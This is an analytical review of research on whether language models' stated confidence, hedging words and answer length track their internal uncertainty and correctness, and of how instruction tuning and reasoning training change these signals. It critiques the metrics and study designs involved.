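The top row has little to do with self-knowledge, although it looks like a clear loss from tuning. For that row, Zhang and colleagues averaged both kinds of confidence over all the questions in each combination of task, model and prompt, then correlated the averages. A correlation of zero means that a tuned model with higher average probabilities on a task does not state higher average confidence there. It doesn't measure whether the model states less confidence on the particular questions it is unsure about.

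The second row addresses that. Across individual questions, the correlation was weak everywhere, with a mean of 0.135 over all settings. It was slightly higher in the tuned models, but the difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.054). Tuning therefore did no visible harm on the measure that matters most here, although there was little correlation to reduce.

Pooling base and tuned models gives a misleading correlation of 0.48 between averages. This is higher than in either group alone because tuned models score higher on both kinds of confidence. The medical and trivia questions had the same pooling problem.

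Why would the correlation between averages vanish after tuning? Zhang and colleagues point to compression. The average probability of the chosen option was 0.57 or 0.60 in the base models, depending on the prompt, and 0.88 in the tuned ones, although the tuned models were no more accurate. Their stated scores also bunched near the top of the scale. If the noise $e$ stays the same while the internal signal varies less, the correlation must fall. With $f(u) = u$ and independent noise,

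$$r = \frac{\sigma_u}{\sqrt{\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_e^2}}.$$

If both standard deviations are 0.2, $r$ is 0.71. If the standard deviation of internal confidence then shrinks to 0.05, $r$ drops to 0.24, even though the model turns internal confidence into stated confidence exactly as before.

In a regression on all the settings, the spread of stated scores helped predict the correlation between the two kinds of confidence, but whether a model was tuned was not a significant predictor. This doesn't show that tuning is unimportant, because tuning probably causes much of the change in spread, and controlling for spread removes that part of the effect.

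A model's stated confidence can also match its internal probabilities without reflecting whether its answers are right. In one of the eight tasks, the model has to pick which misspelling of a film or band name is a joke. Accuracy was relatively low on this task, but stated and internal confidence agreed unusually well. Zhang and colleagues suggest that both may have depended on how familiar the names looked.

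### Praise, insults and a toaster

If a model's stated confidence depended only on its internal confidence, an irrelevant remark before the question should not change it. Zhang and colleagues tested this by opening the prompt with criticism, praise, or nonsense such as a remark about discussing philosophy with a toaster.

| Opening | Average stated confidence (0–10) | Correlation with internal confidence |
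|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.27 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.15 |
| Praise | 8.81 | 0.13 |
| Irrelevant remark | 8.65 | 0.18 |

All three raised stated confidence and weakened its link to the model's own probabilities. Even telling the model that it knew nothing about logic made it state slightly higher confidence. When the researchers instead asked for scores that reflected the model's own probabilities, neither the stated confidence nor its link to those probabilities changed significantly.

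This is good evidence that surface features of a prompt change the stated score. But the three models tested appear to have been base versions, so it is not evidence about tuning. Even before any post-training, a model can have the kind of habit that the style explanation describes.

### Free answers, where tuned models did better

For the two free-answer tasks, Zhang and colleagues sampled five answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and computed the semantic entropy, which increases as the meanings vary more. If a model's stated confidence reflects this variation, confidence should be high when entropy is low.

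In ten pairs of base and tuned Llama and Mistral models, each tested on two tasks, the tuned model had the stronger correlation in 18 of 20 comparisons. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the correlation averaged 0.40 for tuned models and 0.19 for base models. On CoQA, where the model answers a series of questions about a passage, it averaged 0.08 for tuned models and −0.03 for base models.

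The prompts, rather than self-knowledge gained in training, may explain part of this result. They contained example answers with random confidence scores, including a correct answer about when digital telephone networks began, followed by a confidence of 0. A base model is good at continuing patterns, and the pattern here was that confidence is unrelated to the answer. A tuned model may be more likely to follow the written instructions instead.

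The multiple-choice prompts also differed by model type. Prompts for base models included two worked examples with middling scores (5 and 6, or 4 and 5), while prompts for tuned models included instructions and one formatting example with a score of 2. Zhang and colleagues had found that very high example scores raised the models' own scores, and that two identical example scores made the models' scores cluster together. The difference in prompts could therefore explain some of the gap between base and tuned models.

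A smaller experiment suggests that a tuned model's stated confidence scores can still be useful. Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question from GPT-4.1-nano on the multiple-choice tasks. A majority vote was right 73.1% of the time, and a vote weighted by stated confidence was right 78.3%. The weighted vote needed a prompt that asked for confidence, which could itself have changed the answers, so the scores may not account for the whole gain.

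### Better calibration from a higher average

In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) studied three model pairs (Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B) on the multiple-choice sets ARC-Easy (school science questions), MMLU and CommonsenseQA. They took the option with the highest probability as the model's answer, then asked the model how likely that answer was to be right.

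On ARC-Easy, tuning raised the Llama model's average stated confidence from 49.2% to 90.4%, while its accuracy stayed at 82.2%. Its uncertainty over the options, measured as entropy on a scale from 0 to 1, fell only slightly, from 0.188 to 0.173. This is a clear case of tuning changing a model's stated confidence while leaving its knowledge nearly unchanged.

The calibration of that stated confidence *improved*, with ECE falling from 33.0 to 8.5 percentage points. A little algebra shows how. ECE adds up the gaps between accuracy and confidence in each bin without letting positive and negative gaps cancel, so it can never be smaller than the overall gap:

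$$\text{ECE} \;\geq\; \bigl|\,\overline{\text{acc}} - \overline{\text{conf}}\,\bigr|.$$

For the base model, the gap between average stated confidence and average accuracy is 82.2 − 49.2 = 33.0 points, equal to its ECE. For the tuned model, it is 90.4 − 82.2 = 8.2 points, nearly all of its ECE of 8.5. Tuning narrowed this gap, and the calibration score improved accordingly. These figures don't measure whether the model states more confidence on the questions it gets right.

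Stated confidence rose after tuning in all nine combinations of model and question set, but its calibration error (ECE) improved in six and worsened in three. The same arithmetic explains these mixed results. For Llama, ECE improved on ARC-Easy and CommonsenseQA, where the base model's stated confidence had been far too low, and worsened on MMLU, where the tuned model stated 91.8% confidence but got only 68.4% of answers right. The calibration of the models' probabilities worsened in all nine combinations.

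Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the calibration of stated confidence generally got worse after tuning, but they asked for the model's confidence in all four options of each question. Three options are wrong, so the right average confidence is 25%, and a model that gives high numbers to everything is poorly calibrated. How tuning affects this calibration depends a good deal on how far the base model's average confidence was from the accuracy on the particular test.

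Proskurina and colleagues also sampled five explanations per question from each model and measured how much their wording overlapped. The tuned models' explanations overlapped more on every question set. This could have been a side effect of choosing different answers or writing at a different length. To check, they kept only the CommonsenseQA questions where both versions of a model chose the same answer (904 to 1,104 of 1,200, depending on the model) and cut each pair of explanations to the length of the shorter one. The tuned models' explanations still overlapped more, though the differences were small.

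They applied this matching only to the explanations, not to the confidence scores. The matching still matters for anyone who estimates uncertainty from repeated answers. If tuning makes a model word its explanations more uniformly, a measure that compares wording will show less disagreement, even if the model has no better reason to be sure.

### The internal signal after tuning

If tuning mostly changes what models state, their probabilities should remain about as good at separating right answers from wrong ones. Cacioli tested this with one pair, Llama-3-8B in its base and instruct versions, as part of a study of 224,000 answers to factual questions. The confidence measure was the average log probability of the answer's tokens, so no wording was involved. Cacioli then computed how much of the uncertainty about correctness this measure removes:

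$$\frac{I(\text{correct};\,\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}.$$

The ratio measures how much seeing the model's confidence reduces uncertainty about whether an answer is right, as a fraction of the initial uncertainty. It is 0 if confidence is useless for predicting whether the answer is right and 1 if it predicts this perfectly.

On TriviaQA, the ratio was 0.300 for the base model and 0.263 for the instruct model. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the instruct model had the higher ratio, 0.157 compared with 0.145. The AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.847 before tuning and 0.833 after. These results, from one pair of models, show no sign of a general loss.

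Tuning also makes little practical difference to how much accuracy a model gains by answering only when it is more confident. When each model answers only the half of the TriviaQA questions on which it is most confident, accuracy rises from 47.8% to 74.0% for the base model and from 58.4% to 82.8% for the instruct model.

The averages combine subjects in which the ratio moved in opposite directions. It fell from 0.256 in the base model to 0.140 in the instruct model for science and technology, but rose from 0.269 to 0.350 for sports. Tuning may therefore have made confidence less informative in some fields and more informative in others, although the science figure is based on only 634 questions.

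Huang and colleagues report a much worse result. Semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models and 0.51 in tuned ones. When they resampled the tuned models' confident errors, the models repeated the same invented answer every time in 68.4% of cases. Because this sampling used confident errors, which are by selection the hardest to catch, the drop may not hold for ordinary answers. The two results could also both be right, since a model can repeat a wrong answer consistently and still give it a slightly lower probability than a right one.

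Tuned models also seem to still use a representation of stated confidence that they had before tuning. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a direction in the hidden states of base models that corresponds to stated confidence. Adding it to the hidden states of the tuned versions changed their stated confidence in all three model families tested. This doesn't show that tuned models use the representation to report their chances of being right.

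Post-training may add abilities related to self-knowledge. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that post-trained models can tell when they are reading their own output and that base models cannot. A difference between base and tuned models may therefore be one of ability rather than style.

### A withdrawn ratio and a faulty scorer

An earlier version of Cacioli's paper used another measure, the M-ratio, which comes from experiments on people. In a typical experiment, a person decides whether a faint signal was present and then rates their confidence. Researchers use the decisions to compute sensitivity, $d'$, which measures how well the person tells signal from no signal. They use the confidence ratings to compute meta-$d'$, the sensitivity an ideal observer would need to produce such ratings. The M-ratio is meta-$d'$ divided by $d'$. A value of 1 means the ratings reflect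 all the information behind the decisions.

A model that answers "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" makes no such two-way decision. The earlier version used correctness instead, so both halves of the ratio came from the same table of correctness against confidence, which keeps the ratio near 1 whatever the model does. The remaining differences between models almost perfectly followed whether confidence varied more among right answers or among wrong ones. Cacioli therefore dropped the M-ratio.

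The survey by Liu and colleagues still repeats the old result, a slightly lower M-ratio for the instruct version of Llama 3, especially in science, and the conclusion that RLHF may damage metacognition in technical subjects. The drop in science does reappear with the new measure. But RLHF is only one possible cause, because comparing the first and last versions of a model cannot isolate the effect of one stage of training.

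The scorer's bias against long answers, described earlier, also affected the comparison between models. Correcting this bias raised the measured accuracy of Mistral's instruct model from 42.7% to 56.0%. On TriviaQA, the information in the model's confidence fell from 0.328, the highest of the four models, to 0.206, the third highest.

A scorer's mistakes could make a model's confidence look more informative than it is, probably because wordy answers have different average token probabilities from short ones. If the scorer marks correct but wordy answers as wrong, the probabilities will predict its verdicts, and the researcher will mistake this for the model's knowledge of its own errors.

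The correction also affected the Llama pair. On Natural Questions, the instruct model led the base model by 0.192 to 0.140 before the correction and by only 0.157 to 0.145 after it. A further check by hand found that 18.4% of the answers the corrected scorer rejected were right, and that this error rate differed between models by a factor of 2.4. I would not put much weight on either small gap between the base and instruct versions, whichever version it favors.

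### Models with no tuning at all

Chen and colleagues found that their Classical Chinese model's probabilities separated real events from invented ones, but that it hedged more often on familiar questions. They draw the strong conclusion that a model will not learn to express ignorance from text alone and needs explicit training such as RLHF.

Their evidence supports a narrower claim. They repeated the test on seven other untuned models, four English GPT-2 models and three Japanese ones, and none hedged significantly more on unfamiliar questions. But the largest of these, GPT-2 XL, has only 1.56 billion parameters, and size clearly mattered for the internal signal. The two smallest Japanese models did not separate real from invented history, while the one with 1.3 billion parameters did. Hedging on unfamiliar questions could likewise appear only in larger models. GPT-2 XL was the only one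 of the eight models that hedged more on unfamiliar questions (4.7% versus 2.7%), though with 30 questions in total this could easily be chance.

The reversed pattern in Classical Chinese is also less certain than its p-value of 0.023 suggests, because the test treats the seven training snapshots as independent. The rate on unfamiliar questions varied between about 2% and 8% from one snapshot to the next.

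The Japanese models, trained on Wikipedia and web text, hedged in at most 0.7% of answers, so they too seem to have copied the habits of their sources. This experiment can't rule out that models would hedge more informatively if they were trained on a corpus in which writers mostly say "not sure" when they are unsure.

Larger base models already do better when a prompt asks for confidence. In the test with the toaster, three base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters stated confidence scores that correlated at 0.27 with their probabilities when no remark came first. This took only a few examples in the prompt and no RLHF. Chen and colleagues did not test tuned models, so they could not show that RLHF supplies what base models lack. Reward models often give hedged answers lower scores, and deliberate training on uncertainty is a more obvious candidate than RLHF.

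### What "before" and "after" contain

A released tuned model has usually been through several kinds of training, which can have different effects. The developers of Tülu 3 published a checkpoint after each stage, so Huang and colleagues could track the confident errors from the Llama base model through each stage of tuning. The count rose from 63 in the base model to 258 after instruction tuning, 621 after training on preference pairs, and 852 after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. There is some doubt about the exact counts, but the increase began before any training on preference data, so RLHF cannot be the whole cause.

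Confident right answers also became more common, rising from 6.5% to 24.6% of all questions. The share of confident answers that were right fell from about 96% to 87%, so high probability became a weaker but still useful sign of correctness.

In a second series of checkpoints, built on Mistral-7B, confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after instruction tuning and then rose to 655. The number fell because the instruction-tuned version answered in whole sentences, and the less predictable filler words lowered the average probability, not because the model had become less confident in its answers. Answer length can therefore distort even a measure that ignores what the words mean.

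Experiments that hold the starting model and data fixed confirm that the type of training affects a model's confidence. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same tasks in three ways. The AUROC of its confidence was 0.879 after training on example answers, 0.809 after reinforcement learning and 0.785 after training on preference pairs. Results also depend on when confidence is measured. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) reports that after reinforcement learning, a model's confidence was poorly calibrated before it reasoned through a problem, but afterwards was the most useful of the methods compared for picking out reliable answers.

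The "before" model is also becoming less clear-cut. *FineInstructions* (2026) describes how to turn ordinary documents into billions of instruction-answer pairs, using about 18 million templates based on real user requests. Models trained from scratch on these pairs alone gave better free-form answers than models with standard pretraining. A base model trained this way would have learned how an assistant writes before any post-training.

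That does not show that any of the base models above were trained on such text. But web pages collected since chatbots became popular probably include many of their replies, and a base model trained on those pages may already have picked up some of their style. Comparing it with its tuned version would understate how much of the wording comes from assistant-style text. GPT-2, released in 2019, and the Classical Chinese model avoid this problem, but they are far smaller than the models whose self-knowledge is in question.

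## Hedging in answers when nobody asks for confidence

Most of the studies in the previous section asked models to state their confidence. Users rarely do this, and the hedges in an ordinary answer can predict correctness better or worse than the scores a model gives on request. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) measured both on SimpleQA, a set of short, hard factual questions. The unprompted wording of Claude Sonnet 4 separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.62, while the percentages it gave on request did no better than chance (0.49). For GPT-5, the wording was at chance (0.50) and the percentages reached 0.72.

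### Which hedges are about the fact

Many phrases that look like hedges have nothing to do with whether the answer is right. They may be polite, warn of a danger, disclaim expertise or mention a lack of live data. A word list can't distinguish these uses. The list in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) contains "might", "could", "may", "perhaps", "possibly", "maybe", "probably", "likely", "unclear", "uncertain" and any word that starts with "seem" or "appear". A match doesn't count if "not", "no" or a similar word is among the three words before it. Here is how the list would score eight invented sentences.

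| Sentence | Matches | What it expresses |
|---|---|---|
| It was probably signed in 1648. | 1 | Doubt about the date |
| I think it was 1648. | 0 | Doubt about the date |
| I do not know, perhaps 1648. | 0 | Doubt about the date |
| The text first appeared in 1648. | 1 | A plain claim |
| You might prefer a shorter version. | 1 | Politeness |
| Mixing the two could kill you. | 1 | A safety warning |
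| I'm not a doctor, but the usual dose is 400 mg. | 0 | A disclaimer |
| I can't see live prices, so this may be out of date. | 1 | A lack of live data |

The list flags one of the three sentences that express doubt about the date, and four of the five that don't. In the third sentence, the "not" in "I do not know" cancels the "perhaps". These sentences are deliberately awkward, and the list was made for explanations of moral verdicts, where it probably works better. But *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) notes that detecting hedges depends heavily on the subject area, and that earlier work does not distinguish performed hesitancy from real doubt.

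The number of hedge words also depends on the length of the answer. *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations* (2024) uses the number of hedge words in an unprompted answer as a measure of uncertainty. Sadi and colleagues found that answers to medical questions became about 45% longer when the user claimed to be a patient, a physician or a researcher. If a model always used one hedge word per hundred words, its count would also rise by about 45%, even though the question and the model's knowledge had not changed.

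Safety caveats were coded separately, on 50 questions such as why one should never mix bleach and ammonia. These caveats appeared in 90.8% of answers to anonymous users and in 99.2% when the prompt began "I'm a patient who was just prescribed this", even though some of the questions were about ladders or grease fires. A word list would count many of these caveats as doubt.

### Hedges on right and wrong answers

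In their main experiment, Sadi and colleagues gave 142 factual questions to five models with public weights: Nemotron 3 Super, Qwen3-Next-80B, gpt-oss-120b, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. The questions came from TriviaQA, MMLU and TruthfulQA, the last of which is built around common misconceptions. Each question had a clear version and one with a key detail missing. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Nobody asked the models for their confidence, but the system prompt told them to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged hedging.

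On the three-level scale described earlier (hedged, qualified, assertive), the raters marked 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones as hedged. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so a hedge did indicate a higher chance of error. But 75.3% of wrong answers were not hedged, ranging from 60.8% for Gemma 4 to 82.5% for Nemotron. Nearly all of these were plain or mildly qualified statements, and only 2.1% of wrong answers were assertive. Some "qualified" answers contained weak hedges such as "likely", so the share of wrong answers without any hedge is somewhat lower than 75.3%.

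The AUROC of 0.56 is low partly because the models rarely hedge. Under the bell-curve model from the first section, an internal signal with an AUROC of about 0.65 would produce hedging rates of 24.7% and 11.1%. Such a signal would still predict errors poorly, but better than the hedges do.

### What separate baselines can exclude

The raw figures could reflect a habit of hedging on hard topics, which is why Sadi and colleagues fitted the statistical model with separate baselines mentioned in the first section. For question $i$ and language model $m$, this mixed-effects regression has the form

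$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(\text{hedge}_{im}) = \alpha + a_i + b_m + \gamma\,\text{wrong}_{im}.$$

The term $a_i$ accounts for whatever makes all five models hedge more on a question, such as a medical topic or obvious difficulty, and $b_m$ accounts for each model's general tendency to hedge. After these adjustments, $\gamma$ compares wrong answers with right ones. The odds of a hedge were $e^\gamma = 2.45$ times as high for wrong answers (95% confidence interval 1.53 to 3.93).

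This is evidence against explaining the models' hedges solely by a shared habit of hedging on certain topics, or solely by difficulty common to all the models. In either case, the odds ratio should be close to 1.

But this kind of regression assumes that the baselines $a_i$ are unrelated to how often a question gets wrong answers. If harder questions also get more hedges, $\gamma$ will include some of that difference, especially with at most ten answers per question. Comparing only answers to the same question would avoid this.

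A hedging style specific to each model could also explain the result. Suppose Gemma hedges on medicine and is bad at medicine, while Qwen hedges on history and is bad at history. Neither $a_i$ nor $b_m$ captures this pattern, so it would raise $\gamma$ even if each model hedged at random within its weak subject. Researchers would need a measure of internal uncertainty to distinguish this from self-knowledge. Sadi and colleagues had none, because the cloud service returned no token probabilities and they did not run the repeated questioning they had planned.

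### Questions with a detail missing

When a key detail was missing, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer in 33.7% of cases. They answered the rest with an error rate of 52.0%, compared with 39.1% on the clear versions. Only 27 of these 471 answers mentioned the missing context or stated what the model had assumed.

| | Wrong answers with a hedge | Right answers with a hedge |
|---|---|---|
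| Clear question | 22.3% | 8.2% |
| Detail missing | 27.3% | 16.4% |

Sadi and colleagues emphasise the first column, where the difference was not statistically significant (odds ratio 1.34, p = 0.27). They conclude that the wording of a guess does not reveal that it is a guess. Combining the columns gives a less bleak result, with the share of all answers containing a hedge rising from about 14% to 22%. Most of the relative increase was on right answers, but a model that knew it was guessing should hedge even when its guess happened to be right.

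The increase doesn't establish self-knowledge either, since the phrase "this chief" is an obvious surface cue when the question doesn't identify a chief. The models may also have asked for clarification when they were least sure and answered when guessing was easier. A study that looks only at hedges would miss this response to uncertainty.

### Comparing the wording with the model's own disagreement

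*Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) introduced a way to directly compare a model's hedges with its internal uncertainty. In the answer "I think the bridge opened in 1932," for example, the hedge is "I think."

1. Ask the same question 20 more times, with some randomness in the sampling.
2. Count the answers that contradict 1932. If there are 8, the model's confidence is 1 − 8/20 = 0.6.
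3. Have a second language model, the judge, estimate how likely a reader would think the claim is, going only by the wording. This is the answer's decisiveness. Say it is 0.7.
4. Subtract the gap between the two from 1. The faithfulness of this answer is 1 − |0.7 − 0.6| = 0.9.

Without the "I think", decisiveness would be about 1 and faithfulness 0.6. An answer with several claims gets the average of their scores. The score doesn't depend on whether the bridge really opened in 1932, so it tests whether wording matches internal uncertainty, but not whether that uncertainty predicts errors.

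A model that never hedges can still get a high average on easy questions, because it is confident about most of them. Yona and colleagues therefore sort answers into ten bins by confidence and give each bin equal weight. They call the result conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG), and a model that always sounds certain scores 0.5 on it.

The tests covered GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three Gemini models. When simply asked for a one-sentence answer, none of the models hedged, and the scores were between 0.52 and 0.57. An instruction to hedge when uncertain raised the best score to 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on PopQA, a set of questions about often obscure people and works, but the correlation between decisiveness and confidence remained weak. The scores exclude questions that a model declined to answer. The share of these questions rose from 1% to 10% with the instruction, so the scores may omit some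 of the most appropriate expressions of doubt.

### Constant hedging also raises the score

A model can beat 0.5 without tracking its uncertainty at all. If it words every answer with the same decisiveness $d$, and confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, then

$$\text{cMFG} = 1 - \int_0^1 |d-v|\,dv = 1 - \frac{d^2+(1-d)^2}{2}.$$

A model that gives every answer the same decisiveness $d$ scores 0.50 for $d = 1$, 0.66 for $d = 0.8$ and 0.75 for $d = 0.5$. So a model that said every answer had a 50% chance of being right would score higher than any model in the study. Yona and colleagues state that random decisiveness also scores 0.5, but this holds only if every answer is either fully decisive or not decisive at all. Decisiveness drawn evenly from the whole range scores 0.67.

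This matters for *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025), which used the same score on 16 models and ten datasets. When the models weren't asked to hedge, their average decisiveness was near 1.0 and their average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. With the best of four simple hedging instructions for each dataset, average scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.62. *MetaFaith* then added a system prompt that told the model it had "high metacognitive sensitivity", meaning an accurate sense of its own confidence, and listed hedging phrases with the probabilities people attach to them, such as 0.92 for "almost certain" and 0.69 for "probably". Average scores for the 14 models tested rose to between 0.63 and 0.69.

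A model that put "there's a very good chance that" in front of every answer would do about as well. That phrase has a probability of 0.81 on the list, which gives a score of 0.66. Only two of the 140 combinations of model and dataset scored above the 0.75 that constant hedging can reach. These scores can't show that the models hedged selectively, though they may well have done so.

### Telling a model to be shy

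Giving a model a personality is one way to test the effect of style. If a model told to be shy hedges more on everything, its threshold for hedging has changed but its sensitivity has not. In addition to the simple hedging instruction, Liu and colleagues gave five models a prompt that described "an assistant with a shy and bashful personality" and asked for caution and humility. Average scores on three question sets fell by 0.04 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.03 for GPT-4o-Mini, rose by 0.04 for Qwen2.5-7B, and did not change for two Llama models.

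These small changes do not settle the question. Lowering decisiveness on every answer first raises the score, then reduces it once $d$ falls below 0.5, so a large shift in threshold could leave the score unchanged. The prompt also told the model to show hesitance if it was uncertain, so it specified more than a personality. A cleaner test would compare how often the model hedges when its repeated answers agree and when they disagree, with and without the shy instruction. If the instruction raised the odds of hedging by the same factor whether the answers agreed or disagreed, only the threshold would have moved.

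The metacognitive prompt is more informative. Liu and colleagues also tested a version with the list of phrases but no mention of metacognition.

| Score on PopQA | Simple instruction | Phrase list only | List and metacognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

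The list alone produced between half and three quarters of the gain. The claim about metacognition added the rest, either because it led the models to use their internal uncertainty better or because it made them hedge more. In a separate comparison, three graduate students judged how well sets of three answers conveyed confidence, and they preferred answers written with the full prompt 83% of the time. More hedging could have influenced their judgments too.

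Later work found that a metacognitive prompt made the choice of hedge *less* informative. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, computed a model's average confidence, based on repeated answers, when it used each phrase, regardless of how people read the phrase. If a model uses "perhaps" and "probably" for different degrees of doubt, these averages should differ. Across 13 models, all told to use hedges when uncertain, the averages were close together. Their standard deviation within a dataset was typically 8% to 29% of their mean. With a metacognitive prompt, this percentage fell in all four models tested, for instance from 29% to 13% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 17% to 12% for Qwen3-32B.

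This fits a change in style better than a gain in self-knowledge. However, the measure gives rare and common phrases equal weight, so a model could use its many hedging phrases interchangeably and still choose well whether to hedge. Most of the consistent information came from that choice. For Qwen3-32B, the ranking of phrases by confidence correlated at 0.88 between datasets when Liu and Cohan counted plain statements as a phrase, and at 0.27 when they left plain statements out.

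Tao and colleagues provide the best evidence that instructions to hedge change more than a model's tone. They used AUROC to measure how well an answer's wording predicted whether it was correct, and a model that hedged every answer alike would score 0.5. On SimpleQA, telling the models to hedge when uncertain raised the AUROC in all ten, from 0.62 to 0.82 for Claude Sonnet 4 but only from 0.50 to 0.53 for GPT-5. The added hedges must therefore have fallen more often on wrong answers than on correct ones.

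Better sensitivity is only one possible reason. As the bell-curve example showed, when a model that is reluctant to hedge lowers its threshold, its hedges become more informative even if its internal signal stays the same. The models may also have hedged on questions that look hard to any model. Tao and colleagues also treated a refusal as zero confidence, so if the grader marked refusals as not correct, each refusal would raise the AUROC even though the model hadn't hedged an answer. Still, Claude Sonnet 4 evidently had information about its errors, or about the difficulty of the questions, that its unprompted wording mostly left out.

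### How the reader affects the score

All the scores based on decisiveness depend on how someone reads the words. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) gave 94 people and ten language models sentences like "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets." They asked for a number showing how sure Maria was, not whether she was right. Seven of the models gave answers broadly similar to people's. But when the statements could be fact-checked, whether they were true affected the models' answers much more than people's.

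A judge with this bias can create apparent self-knowledge. A model might answer every question with "It's probably X". If the judge recognises which answers are right and scores "probably" as 0.8 in those and 0.6 in the rest, decisiveness will separate right from wrong answers perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, even though all the information comes from the judge. Real biases are smaller than in this example, but so are many of the effects above.

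Judges also vary in how well they match human readers. Yona and colleagues reported that their judge generally agreed with people, but when Liu and colleagues tested the same scoring method on 300 hedged answers, its correlation with human ratings was only 0.21, compared with 0.67 for their own method. Tao and colleagues trained a small model on human ratings, and its typical error was about 7 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 17 for the earlier method with GPT-5 as the judge. But they had first discarded ratings far from the average, which makes people seem to agree more than they do. They acknowledge that "I believe the answer is apple" could reasonably mean 30% or 70%.

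*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, which covers fine-tuning for faithful hedges, uses the average probabilities that readers assign to 35 common expressions, taken from a meta-analysis. An average doesn't show how much readers disagree. If half of readers take a phrase to mean 30% and half 70%, its average is 50%, the same as for "about even", on which nearly everyone agrees. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, therefore represent each hedged statement by a distribution of readings, with one parameter for the average and another for how closely readers agree.

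Even with a perfect reader, a low score would not prove that a model lacks self-knowledge, because models can choose words badly even when they are given the right number. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models simulated predictions about floods, cancer and other events, and had them choose among seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models often chose a weaker phrase for a higher probability. Giving them the exact probability, so that they had nothing to estimate, did not solve the problem.

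## Length and step-by-step writing as signs of difficulty

Unlike the meaning of a hedge, an answer's length in tokens doesn't depend on a reader's interpretation. But an answer can be long for several reasons, some of them unrelated to self-knowledge.

A model may write a longer answer because the task needs more steps. By the schoolbook method, multiplying two three-digit numbers takes 9 single-digit products, while the 11-digit by 12-digit product from the first section takes 132. Any model that shows its working will write more for the larger product, as the shared-difficulty explanation predicts. The model may instead be unsure and keep writing to check its work, start again or list alternatives, which would fit the self-knowledge explanation. Training may also have made long answers the norm, since reward models can favour longer or shorter text.

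Such a norm can have a large effect. Qwen3 models have a setting that turns their written reasoning on or off without changing the weights. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that two of these models averaged 6,324 tokens per problem with reasoning on and 1,405 with it off.

Step-by-step writing is also an ambiguous sign of difficulty. Long multiplication needs partial products, and an unsure model might split a problem up to check each part. But a tuned model may also write numbered steps even for a simple task like boiling an egg, because the replies it learned from used that format.

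### Long answers to short questions

Early evidence that length reflects doubt came from questions with very short answers. In *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) tested 14 models on questions about long documents and academic subjects. They told the models to be as concise as possible and counted any reply of more than three tokens as verbose. They called this verbosity compensation, by analogy with people who hesitate when unsure.

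Verbose replies were less accurate, with a gap of 27.61 percentage points on Qasper, a set of questions about research papers. Accuracy here means recall, the share of the reference answer that appears in the reply. Extra words cannot lower recall, so the scoring did not create this gap. Verbose replies also came with more model uncertainty on all five question sets, measured as perplexity for open models and as disagreement among repeated answers for closed models.

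However, these comparisons are between different questions, so shared difficulty could explain them. A model's general tendency to be verbose also seems to matter, since the average rate of verbose replies ranged from 13.62% for Llama 3 70B to 74.19% for Mistral 7B.

The replies suggest that extra length has more than one cause. One model, asked which costumes some teenagers had to wear, answered "Pig, donkey, rabbit", which may have been a hedge across several possibilities. Another, asked which of two plant genera has more species, wrote "Pistacia has more species" instead of just "Pistacia". That answer was wrong, but the extra words seem to reflect a habit of answering in sentences.

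### Does reasoning training make length informative?

Reasoning models write out their working, called a trace, before they answer. Developers train them with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks or on example traces from other reasoning models. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, by Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), argues that this training changes what trace length indicates. They compared Qwen2.5-Instruct models with reasoning models from the same family on ten datasets, most of them testing knowledge, and treated shorter traces as a sign of confidence.

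Length was a weak signal before reasoning training and a useful one afterwards. For OpenThinker2-32B, a model trained on example traces, length had an average AUROC of 0.728. Across the reasoning models, the AUROC of length was on average within about 3 points (on a 100-point scale) of the AUROC of the confidence that the models stated on request. Length was about as informative when the prompt asked only for an answer, so the signal did not depend on the request for confidence, which can itself lead a model to work through the problem first.

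Devic and colleagues call Qwen2.5-Instruct the base model, but it had already been instruction-tuned. Their comparison therefore isolates how adding reasoning training to a tuned model affects length, not how post-training as a whole affects it.

They also tested whether difficulty explains the result. On 10,000 maths questions that GPT-4o had sorted by difficulty, trace length still predicted errors within each level, but the levels are coarse, so difficulty still varies considerably within each one. OpenThinker2 may also have learned to link length with difficulty from its training data, because the people who built that data treated long traces as a sign of a hard question. Its trace lengths could then partly reflect what was hard for the model that wrote those examples.

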